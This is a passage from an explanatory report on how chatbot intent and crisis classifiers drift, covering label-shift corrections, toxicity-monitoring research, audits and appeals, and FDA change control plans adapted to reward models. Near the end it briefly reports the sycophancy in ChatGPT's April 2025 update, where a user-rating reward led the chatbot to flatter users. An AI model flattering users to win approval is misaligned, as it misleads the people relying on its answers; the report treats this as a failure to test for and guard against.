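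Such averages can change because new people arrive or because existing users change their habits. A later study, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), could separate the two because 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated their complete ChatGPT histories. Over three years, the share of conversations in which users expressed themselves rose from a few percent to roughly a fifth. Among 449 people with long histories, the share was 13.7 percentage points higher in their last three active months than in their first three, so existing users had changed their habits.

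*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) found that simple factual questions fell from 62% to 49% of conversations on Microsoft's Bing Copilot within six months in 2024. Individual users hardly changed, and newcomers caused most of the shift. The source of the shift matters for a classifier because newcomers may ask for the same things in different words.

### How well people agree with the classifier

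OpenAI's researchers don't read the messages they study. Software removes identifying details, and a language model then assigns each message to one of three intents, using up to ten earlier messages as context. "Asking" means seeking information or advice, "doing" means requesting output such as an email or code, and "expressing" covers messages that do neither. To test the classifier, OpenAI compared the model's labels with human labels on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that users had agreed to share.

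Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post on the 2025 study, reports that this test used only 149 conversations and that the human raters often disagreed with each other. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.46 for the topic of a conversation and 0.13 for its quality. Kappa allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

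In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), for example, a classifier of health questions agreed with a human label 82% of the time. Chance alone would have produced 17% agreement, so κ is 0.65 / 0.83, or 0.78.

WildChat is also unrepresentative of ordinary traffic. By the end of Hicke and Tomlinson's study, 55% of WildChat conversations asked for generated text, compared with 12% on Copilot. A classifier's precision, the share of its positive labels that are right, depends on how common the intent is, so precision measured on one collection can be wrong for another. Developers still use WildChat; *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), for instance, refined an intent classifier on WildChat examples and then applied it to workplace conversations.

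Roy Chowdhury and Garimella tested the three-way classifier on the traffic they were studying, with a slightly narrower definition of "expressing". One of them labelled 194 conversations without seeing the model's answers, and agreement with the classifier was κ = 0.55. The classifier was fairly reliable for asking and doing. It found 78% of the conversations the human reader judged expressive, but the reader agreed with only 35% of its expressive labels. A single label cannot describe many of these conversations well because they combine a disclosure with a request, as when a user listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does.

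### Correcting for a new rate

When an intent becomes more common and nothing else changes, a developer can correct the classifier without retraining it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a message has the intent are

odds = [P(message | intent) / P(message | no intent)] · [π / (1 − π)]

where π is the share of all messages with that intent. Under label shift, people with each intent write as they did before, so the first factor stays the same and only π changes. Taking logarithms gives the correction:

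new log-odds = old log-odds + logit(new π) − logit(old π)

If the share of people seeking advice rises from 20% to 35%, the correction adds −0.62 + 1.39 = 0.77 to every message's log-odds. A prediction of 0.50 becomes 0.68, 0.10 becomes 0.19, and 0.90 becomes 0.95, so more messages exceed any fixed threshold.

The assumption fails when people's phrasing changes. In the earlier example, the crisis rate rose from 1% to 10%, and the correct prediction became 50% for a wording nine times as common among students in crisis as among other students. If a popular song has also spread that wording among students in general, it might now be only 1.5 times as common among those in crisis. The correct prediction would then be 14%, but a classifier corrected only for the new crisis rate would still give 50%.

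The opposite error is more dangerous. People in crisis may start using expressions that were absent from the classifier's training data and that it scores at 0.1%. The correction raises that score to only 1.1%, because it applies the same adjustment to every message, whether or not the message contains the new expressions.

### Estimating the new rate without labels

The correction requires the new rate, which nobody has measured. Under label shift, a developer can work it out from how often the classifier flags messages. The flagged share q combines correct flags and false ones:

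q = π · sensitivity + (1 − π) · false-positive rate

Solving for π gives

π = (q − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

A classifier with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate flags 24% of messages when the true rate is 20%. If it later flags 34.5%, the new true rate is (0.345 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 35%.

Another method uses the probabilities themselves. Roitman lists it as expectation maximization for quantification, and it repeats three steps:

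1. Correct every prediction using the current estimate of π, starting from the old rate.
2. Average the corrected predictions.
3. Use that average as the new estimate of π and return to the original predictions.

With the same classifier, calibrated at the old rate of 20%, the successive estimates are 26%, 30% and 33%, and they approach 35%.

Both methods can fail without any visible sign when the assumption is wrong. The donated ChatGPT histories probably contain an example. With a precision of 35% and a sensitivity of 78%, the true share of expressive conversations is about 45% of the measured share, so a measured fifth would correspond to about 9%. If the classifier also labelled about a fifth of the hand-checked conversations as expressive, its false-positive rate was around 14%. If that rate had been constant, the measured share could never have been below 14%, but it began at a few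 percent. The false-positive rate therefore seems to have risen, perhaps because people began to include more about themselves in ordinary requests. If so, some of the measured growth in expression came from a change in how people ask for things.

### A rare intent: people in crisis

Small changes in a classifier's false-positive rate matter most when the intent it detects is rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million messages (0.1%) come from people in crisis, and the classifier has 90% sensitivity and a 0.5% false-positive rate. It correctly flags 900 messages and wrongly flags 4,995, so about 15% of the flagged messages come from people in crisis. If the false-positive rate doubles, for instance because students start to joke about exams in the language of despair, that share falls to about 8%. If people in crisis start using new expressions and sensitivity falls to 60%, the classifier misses 400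 of their messages rather than 100.

| Per million messages | Original traffic | More false positives | Lower sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 900 | 900 | 600 |
| False alerts | 4,995 | 9,990 | 4,995 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 15% | 8% | 11% |
| People missed | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0 | 0.0008 | 0.0006 |

For the last row, the classifier gives all alerts one probability and all other messages another, both correct for the original traffic. The ECE hardly changes because alerts make up only about 1% of messages, so their errors barely affect the average. A classifier that gave every message a 0% chance of crisis would miss all 1,000 people in crisis and still have an ECE of only 0.001.

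The fall from 15% to 8% in the share of correct alerts is large enough to reverse the decision to send them to a human reviewer, because review is worthwhile only above the 10% threshold used earlier. The developer should therefore measure calibration separately for the alerts. According to the sample-size formula for clinical models, reviewing about 200 alerts would usually be enough to detect a fall of this size.

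Counting alerts helps detect only one of the two problems. The extra false positives nearly double the count, from 5,895 to 10,890. The loss of sensitivity lowers it by only 5%, which could easily be mistaken for a quiet week, even though the classifier misses four times as many people.

Estimating the rate without labels would make the problem worse here. If the developer assumes that the false-positive rate is still 0.5%, they would conclude from the extra alerts that 0.66% of messages come from people in crisis, more than six times the true figure. The label-shift correction would then add 1.9 to every message's log-odds and cause even more false alerts.

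### Watching the harmful part of the traffic separately

*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) monitors classifiers of toxic comments, which face a similar problem. It compares recent comments with a reference batch on several measures, including overall wording, attacks on people's identity, the classifier's uncertainty, the toxicity it predicts, and the share of all comments that are toxic but missed. It triggers an update if any one measure crosses its own limit.

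In the first test, the model learned from earlier entries in Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments, and classified entries from 2017. The measure of overall wording reached 0.08, well below its limit of 0.30. Identity attacks rose by 3.3 percentage points, and the rate of missed toxic comments rose by 1.2 points. Both crossed their limits, but monitoring overall wording alone would not have detected either increase.

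There are two reasons for caution. The limit on wording was very lenient, since the measure reached only 0.28 even when the researchers switched to a different dataset. More importantly, only measures that relied on human labels raised an alarm on Civil Comments, while the four that a developer could calculate without labels raised none. Xin and colleagues suggest that a live system could use delayed reviews or weaker signals in place of these labels, but they tested the system only on datasets that already had labels.

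After an alarm, the system retrains a small part of the model on 800 labelled comments chosen for their value as lessons:

- 35% are toxic comments that the model is likely to miss.
- 25% are identity attacks that it is likely to miss.
- 25% are harmless comments that it is likely to flag.
- 15% are comments about which it is most uncertain.

The table compares the models before and after this update. The last column follows from the published accuracy and the share of missed comments:

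| Test data | Toxic comments caught | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, 2017 | 85% → 88% | 22% → 21% |
| DynaHate | 71% → 85% | 63% → 71% |

The update produced a modest but real improvement on Civil Comments. On DynaHate, a set of hate speech examples that people wrote to defeat classifiers, much of the gain came from flagging more examples, whether hateful or not. The researchers also report that their selected examples worked better than 800 random recent comments, balanced between toxic and harmless. But the published figures imply that a third of the Civil Comments test set was toxic for the random method and half for the others, so the methods were probably not tested on the same comments. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that choosing examples carefully works better than choosing them at random.

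The DynaHate test also shows how badly a safety classifier's settings can transfer between datasets. The researchers trained the model on comments from another dataset, Jigsaw, and set its cut-off there to catch at least 85% of toxic comments. On DynaHate, the same cut-off caught 71% and flagged most of the harmless comments. Label shift alone would not have changed the share caught, because that share depends only on how the model scores toxic comments. The toxic comments themselves were different, so adjusting the intercept for a new rate could not have repaired the model.

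Even the better result depends on unusual test data, half of which was toxic. In traffic where 5% of comments are toxic, only 18% of the comments flagged by the updated Civil Comments model would be toxic. Training on deliberately difficult examples can also distort the model's probabilities. Xin and colleagues reset the cut-off on a separate part of the recent data, but a developer who uses the probabilities should recalibrate them on a random sample of current traffic.

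### When the outcome is missing

Unlike a hospital, which eventually learns whether a patient died, a developer rarely learns whether someone who wrote "I can't do this any more" was in danger or tired of homework. Human labels are judgements about the text, and even simple categories are open to dispute. When a blogger at Thoughtful Technologist asked how an email "should look more professional", the classifier labelled the request "asking", though the blogger wanted a rewritten email. Hicke and Tomlinson had two people judge whether a chatbot had completed the user's task, and their agreement was low (κ = 0.25), partly because some users, such as those who wrote only "Hi", had no clear task.

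A single majority label hides disagreement among reviewers. If six of ten trained reviewers think a message suggests a crisis, labeling it as a certain crisis trains the classifier to be overconfident. Recording the 60% preserves more information, though it is the share of reviewers who see a crisis, not the probability that there is one.

Labels are also often missing because reviewers see only the messages that the classifier flags. In the crisis example, they would see 5,895 messages, but none from the 100 people it missed. If sensitivity fell to 60%, they would find 600 people instead of 900 and might conclude that fewer users were in crisis.

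Retraining on these labels can make the gap permanent. The new model learns which flagged messages are false alarms, but it has no examples of people in crisis whose wording the old model scored low. The hospital that refused ECMO to a group of patients had the same problem. The crisis rate is also 15% among the labeled messages, compared with 0.1% in all traffic. The label-shift correction can't safely adjust for that difference, because the classifier selected the messages by their wording.

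### Audits, experts and appeals

Developers have three main ways to find the errors, and each reveals something different:

| Method | What it can find | What it tends to miss | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Any kind of error, in proportion to how often it occurs | Rare errors, unless the sample is huge | Reviewers read messages from people who did nothing to prompt it |
| Expert review of selected cases | Ambiguous messages and dangers that develop over a conversation | Whatever the selection leaves out | Experts read long and often intimate conversations |
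| User appeals | False alarms that users notice and care about | Missed crises, and errors users don't see or report | Low at first, but an appeal may require disclosing more |

Of the three, only a random audit can estimate the overall error rate without further assumptions. But in the crisis example, only about one in 10,000 unflagged messages comes from a person the classifier missed, so reviewers would have to read about 10,000 private messages on average to find one such person.

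Sampling more heavily just below the alert threshold reduces this burden. If the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged messages contain 60 of the 100 missed people, reviewers find one for about every 170 messages they read. Each reviewed message must then count in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so one with a 1 in 50 chance counts as 50 messages. Some of the sample must still come from low-scoring messages, because unfamiliar expressions end up there. A language model could screen the rest, and the human labels could be used to correct its errors, as in prediction-powered monitoring.

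Appeals take little effort to collect and come from the user, who knows their own intent. Someone wrongly refused help with a chemistry lesson may well complain. But a person who was planning harm can lie in an appeal, someone who receives an unnecessary crisis line number will probably ignore it, and a person whose crisis went unnoticed has no decision to appeal. Appeals can therefore push a developer towards fewer alerts even when the classifier is missing more people. They are most useful for finding new kinds of false alarm, which reviewers can then look for in a random sample.

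Privacy protections limit what a developer can check. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* describes a usage sample that excludes people who opted out of sharing messages for training, users who say they are under 18, deleted conversations, and deactivated or banned accounts. These limits are reasonable for published statistics, but a classifier that detects crises or planned harm has to work for some of the people they exclude. OpenAI also merges rare work activities into one category, partly for privacy. Merging a crisis category with others in the same way would hide the changes a developer most needs to see.

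Data donation is a compromise. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study, participants agreed to share their histories, and software on their own computers removed names and contact details before upload. One of the researchers could then read 400 expressive conversations in full. But the participants were paid online workers willing to share everything they had written, and people in crisis may be less willing.

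Reviewers also need to understand the languages that users write in. Among the Indian participants, 89% of conversations that asked ChatGPT to do something were in English, compared with 69% of expressive conversations, in which people talked about themselves. An English-only audit would miss nearly a third of the expressive conversations.

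## Medical software in the United States: approving updates in advance

Hospitals seldom update the clinical models they use, although researchers have tested several ways of doing it. In *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025) found 37 publications from 2010 to 2023 describing 56 models that were in clinical use and predicted a yes-or-no outcome. Developers had updated seven of the models (13%), which were described in only four publications. Four of the updates were recalibrations. Only one team reported when it had made its update, which was two years after development.

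Developers had checked calibration during development for only 18 of the 56 models (32%). For most of the others, nobody had established how accurate the probabilities were to begin with, so later drift would be hard to recognise.

The 13% is a rough figure. A publication about a model's launch cannot include later updates, and the review left out survival models, so it would have excluded QRISK, the British cardiovascular risk model. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (2021) reports that QRISK is updated every year, but describes this as an exception and contrasts it with EuroSCORE, whose second version appeared 13 years after the first.

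Updates are delayed partly because they usually depend on new funding. The same article mentions shortages of suitable new data, software and expertise, and the lack of an agreed way to validate a model that keeps changing. A patient whose condition is stable might also get a different risk estimate each year, which a doctor would have to explain. Having the right staff doesn't seem to be enough. Two hospital groups, in Taiwan and Austria, had standing teams of doctors, data scientists and computer specialists, and together produced about a quarter of the models in the review. Saelmans and colleagues found no updates to any of those models, though many were fairly new.

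Regulation can add to these costs. In the United States, a company that makes a significant change to a medical device, including software, generally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This requirement can't be the main reason updates are rare, because fewer than half of the models in the review came from North America, but it is the obstacle a regulator can most easily remove.

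### The predetermined change control plan

In December 2022 Congress allowed device makers to have future changes authorised in advance. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Once FDA has authorised both, the maker can carry out the planned changes without a new submission. The guidance in force in late 2026 is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The December 2024 version of FDA's guidance describes three parts of a plan:

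1. A description of modifications lists each intended change, how often the maker expects to make it, and whether it will apply everywhere or differ between hospitals.
2. A modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it, with pass marks set beforehand.
3. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and what they do in combination.

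FDA recommends that makers request advance approval for a small number of specific changes that they can test. These changes may include retraining on new data, accepting input from new equipment, or improving performance for a particular group of patients, but the device must keep its intended use. If an update fails its test and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker must record the failure and not release the update.

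The maker compares each new version with the previous version and also with the original device, because small losses can add up. If each update were compared only with the previous version and could lose up to 5 percentage points of sensitivity, five updates that each lost 2 points would all pass, and the device would end up 10 points less sensitive than the original.

### A recalibration that passes, and one that doesn't

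Suppose a company sells software that estimates the risk of kidney injury after cardiac catheterisation and alerts doctors when the risk exceeds 10%. Injuries have become rarer, and a regression on recent patients gives a new intercept of −0.43. The company's plan allows it to update the intercept once a quarter if calibration improves and sensitivity stays within 5 percentage points of the original 80%.

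The new intercept lowers one patient's prediction from 14% to 9.6%, so the patient no longer triggers an alert. If enough patients with injuries lose their alerts this way, sensitivity might fall to 70%. The update would then fail, and the company could not release it even though its probabilities are more accurate.

If the plan also permits a change of threshold, the company can lower it to 6.7%, the recalibrated equivalent of the old 10%. The software then flags the same patients as before, and sensitivity stays at 80%. But a 10% threshold implies that a missed injury is nine times as bad as a false alarm, while a 6.7% threshold implies that it is about 14 times as bad. The company would therefore change this value judgement unintentionally to meet a pass mark meant to protect patients. A better plan would state the ratio of harms and test net benefit, which weights false alarms by that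 ratio.

Refitting the model changes which patients it flags, so the company would have to measure sensitivity again. If the true sensitivity is 80%, the company needs about 500 patients with kidney injuries to have an 80% chance of showing that sensitivity is within the 5-point margin. If 5% of patients have such an injury, that means about 10,000 procedures, far more than a single hospital could supply in a quarter.

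FDA's guidance gives hypothetical examples of changes on either side of the line:

| Device | Within the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within a set margin | Claiming that the alarm predicts instability before it starts |
| Software that analyses pictures of skin lesions | Use on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the specification | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
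| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular disorder | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

The ventilator example is the most relevant to drift. If hospitals adopted a new definition of kidney injury, the company in the earlier example could no longer follow its protocol and would probably need a new submission to make the same quarterly recalibrations as before.

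### What is settled and what is still under discussion

FDA's page for the guidance gives no count of devices with plans. FDA recommends that makers describe their plans in the public summaries of authorised devices, so an outsider could use those summaries to count them. An international forum of device regulators has also finalised principles for such plans, according to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists.

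The rules on monitoring are less settled. In 2025 FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, and in August 2026 it was still consulting on related questions. FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* covers monitoring after release but proposes no change in policy. It is unclear whether the paper responds to the 2025 comments. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) traces it to an advisory meeting in November 2024.

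The paper asks whether FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device before release if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the original tests, checking for drift, and having independent clinicians review samples of real outputs. The paper also asks about companies that build a device on someone else's language model, which the supplier may change without being asked. Regularly re-scoring an anchor set would help detect such a change, as it does for language-model judges. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper received more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice.

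As of October 2026, FDA had also not finished its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that FDA's top priorities for the coming year include finishing this guidance and drafting guidance on generative AI. A year earlier, according to MedTech Dive, FDA had planned to finish the device guidance only if resources allowed.

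RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former head of FDA, for Congress to create separate rules for models that academic hospitals develop for their own use. Gottlieb thinks these models should be regulated, but not as commercial devices. Change control plans would do little for them unless the new rules included something similar.

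### Objections to planning updates in advance

A plan cannot anticipate every kind of drift, but it can partly make up for this by specifying a procedure that works for more than one cause. For example, it could commit the maker to a statistical test that chooses between a new intercept, a new slope and a refit, which would work whether the patients or their care had changed. The procedure would fail if the model needed an input that the plan didn't list, such as the regional infection rates in the British study of COVID-19 deaths. FDA allows plans to include a limited number of new inputs, but a maker writing its plan in 2019 is unlikely to have included infection rates. Changing the plan generally requires another submission.

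A more serious weakness is that a plan permits updates without requiring them. If a maker never carries out its planned changes, FDA does not count that as a deviation. In its guidance, FDA asks makers whether they will monitor real-world performance and, if not, why that is unnecessary. A company could therefore hold an authorised plan for recalibration and still let its model drift for years because it lacks money and staff, the same problem that holds hospitals back.

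Critics can also object that makers test their own updates. FDA can reply that it reviews the pass marks before the maker has any results, that the test data must be separate from the training data, and that the maker must keep records. Departing from a plan can lead to seizure of the product or an injunction. These rules constrain makers but leave some room for abuse, because a maker may repeat a failed test if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. If a bad update has a 2.5% chance of passing each time, it has a 12% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. Review by independent clinicians, as in the discussion paper, would be a stronger safeguard than records alone.

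Whether monitoring should replace some of the testing before release is harder to settle. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA authorisation, has argued since 2024 that it should. It points out that a study before release tests only one version on one population, whereas monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. However, monitoring reveals those failures only after patients have been exposed to them. Replacing some testing with monitoring seems reasonable for devices whose mistakes are minor and quickly visible, but a poor choice for a device that predicts five-year survival, or for one like the sepsis alarm, where successful treatment makes correct predictions look wrong.

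### A plan for a reward model or a crisis classifier

The same structure would suit preference models reasonably well. A plan might contain the following, with limits based on the earlier examples:

| Part of the plan | Reward model | Classifier of users in crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Retraining on newer comparisons collected under the same instructions, or new weights for groups of raters | A new intercept when the crisis rate changes, or a new alert threshold within stated limits |
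| Tests | Accuracy on recent comparisons from each main group of users, and expert review of the chatbot trained with the model | Sensitivity and the share of correct alerts, measured separately for each major language |
| Stop conditions | Accuracy for any group falls below its limit, or experts find more flattery or harmful advice, even if users approve | Sensitivity falls more than 10 points below the original, or fewer than 10% of alerts are correct |
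| Rollback | Restore the previous chatbot as well as the previous reward model | Restore the previous classifier and threshold, then re-score recent messages |
| Changes that need a new review | A new kind of training signal | A new use, such as restricting people's accounts |

A reward model affects users only through the chatbot it trains, so testing or restoring the reward model alone would not be enough. FDA similarly expects device makers to test the whole device after a change.

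Such a plan could have caught the sycophancy in ChatGPT's April 2025 update, but only if somebody had included a test for it. The update added a reward based on users' ratings. This changed the standard for judging answers during training, much like the new reference standard in the ventilator example, so it would have needed a new review. An impact assessment would also have had to cover the combined effect of the update's changes.

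Measuring sensitivity is the hard part for the crisis classifier. If sensitivity is still 90%, about 70 messages from people in crisis are needed for an 80% chance of showing that it has fallen by less than 10 points. If one message in 1,000 comes from someone in crisis, a random sample would have to contain about 70,000 messages, so a realistic plan would sample more heavily near the alert threshold and fix the sampling weights in advance. The plan would also have to name who decides whether a message came from someone in crisis.

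Some published practice already resembles parts of such a plan. Netflix's process for its language-model judges includes a pass mark, human approval and rollback, and OpenAI's promise to let sycophancy block a launch is in effect a stop condition. But both companies set their own limits and decide whether they have met them. The FDA regulates medical devices, not generative AI as such, so the developer of a general chatbot would have no reason to submit a plan to it. The developer could still publish the plan before the first update, or give it to an outside auditor, so that others could check whether the developer had changed the pass marks after seeing the results.
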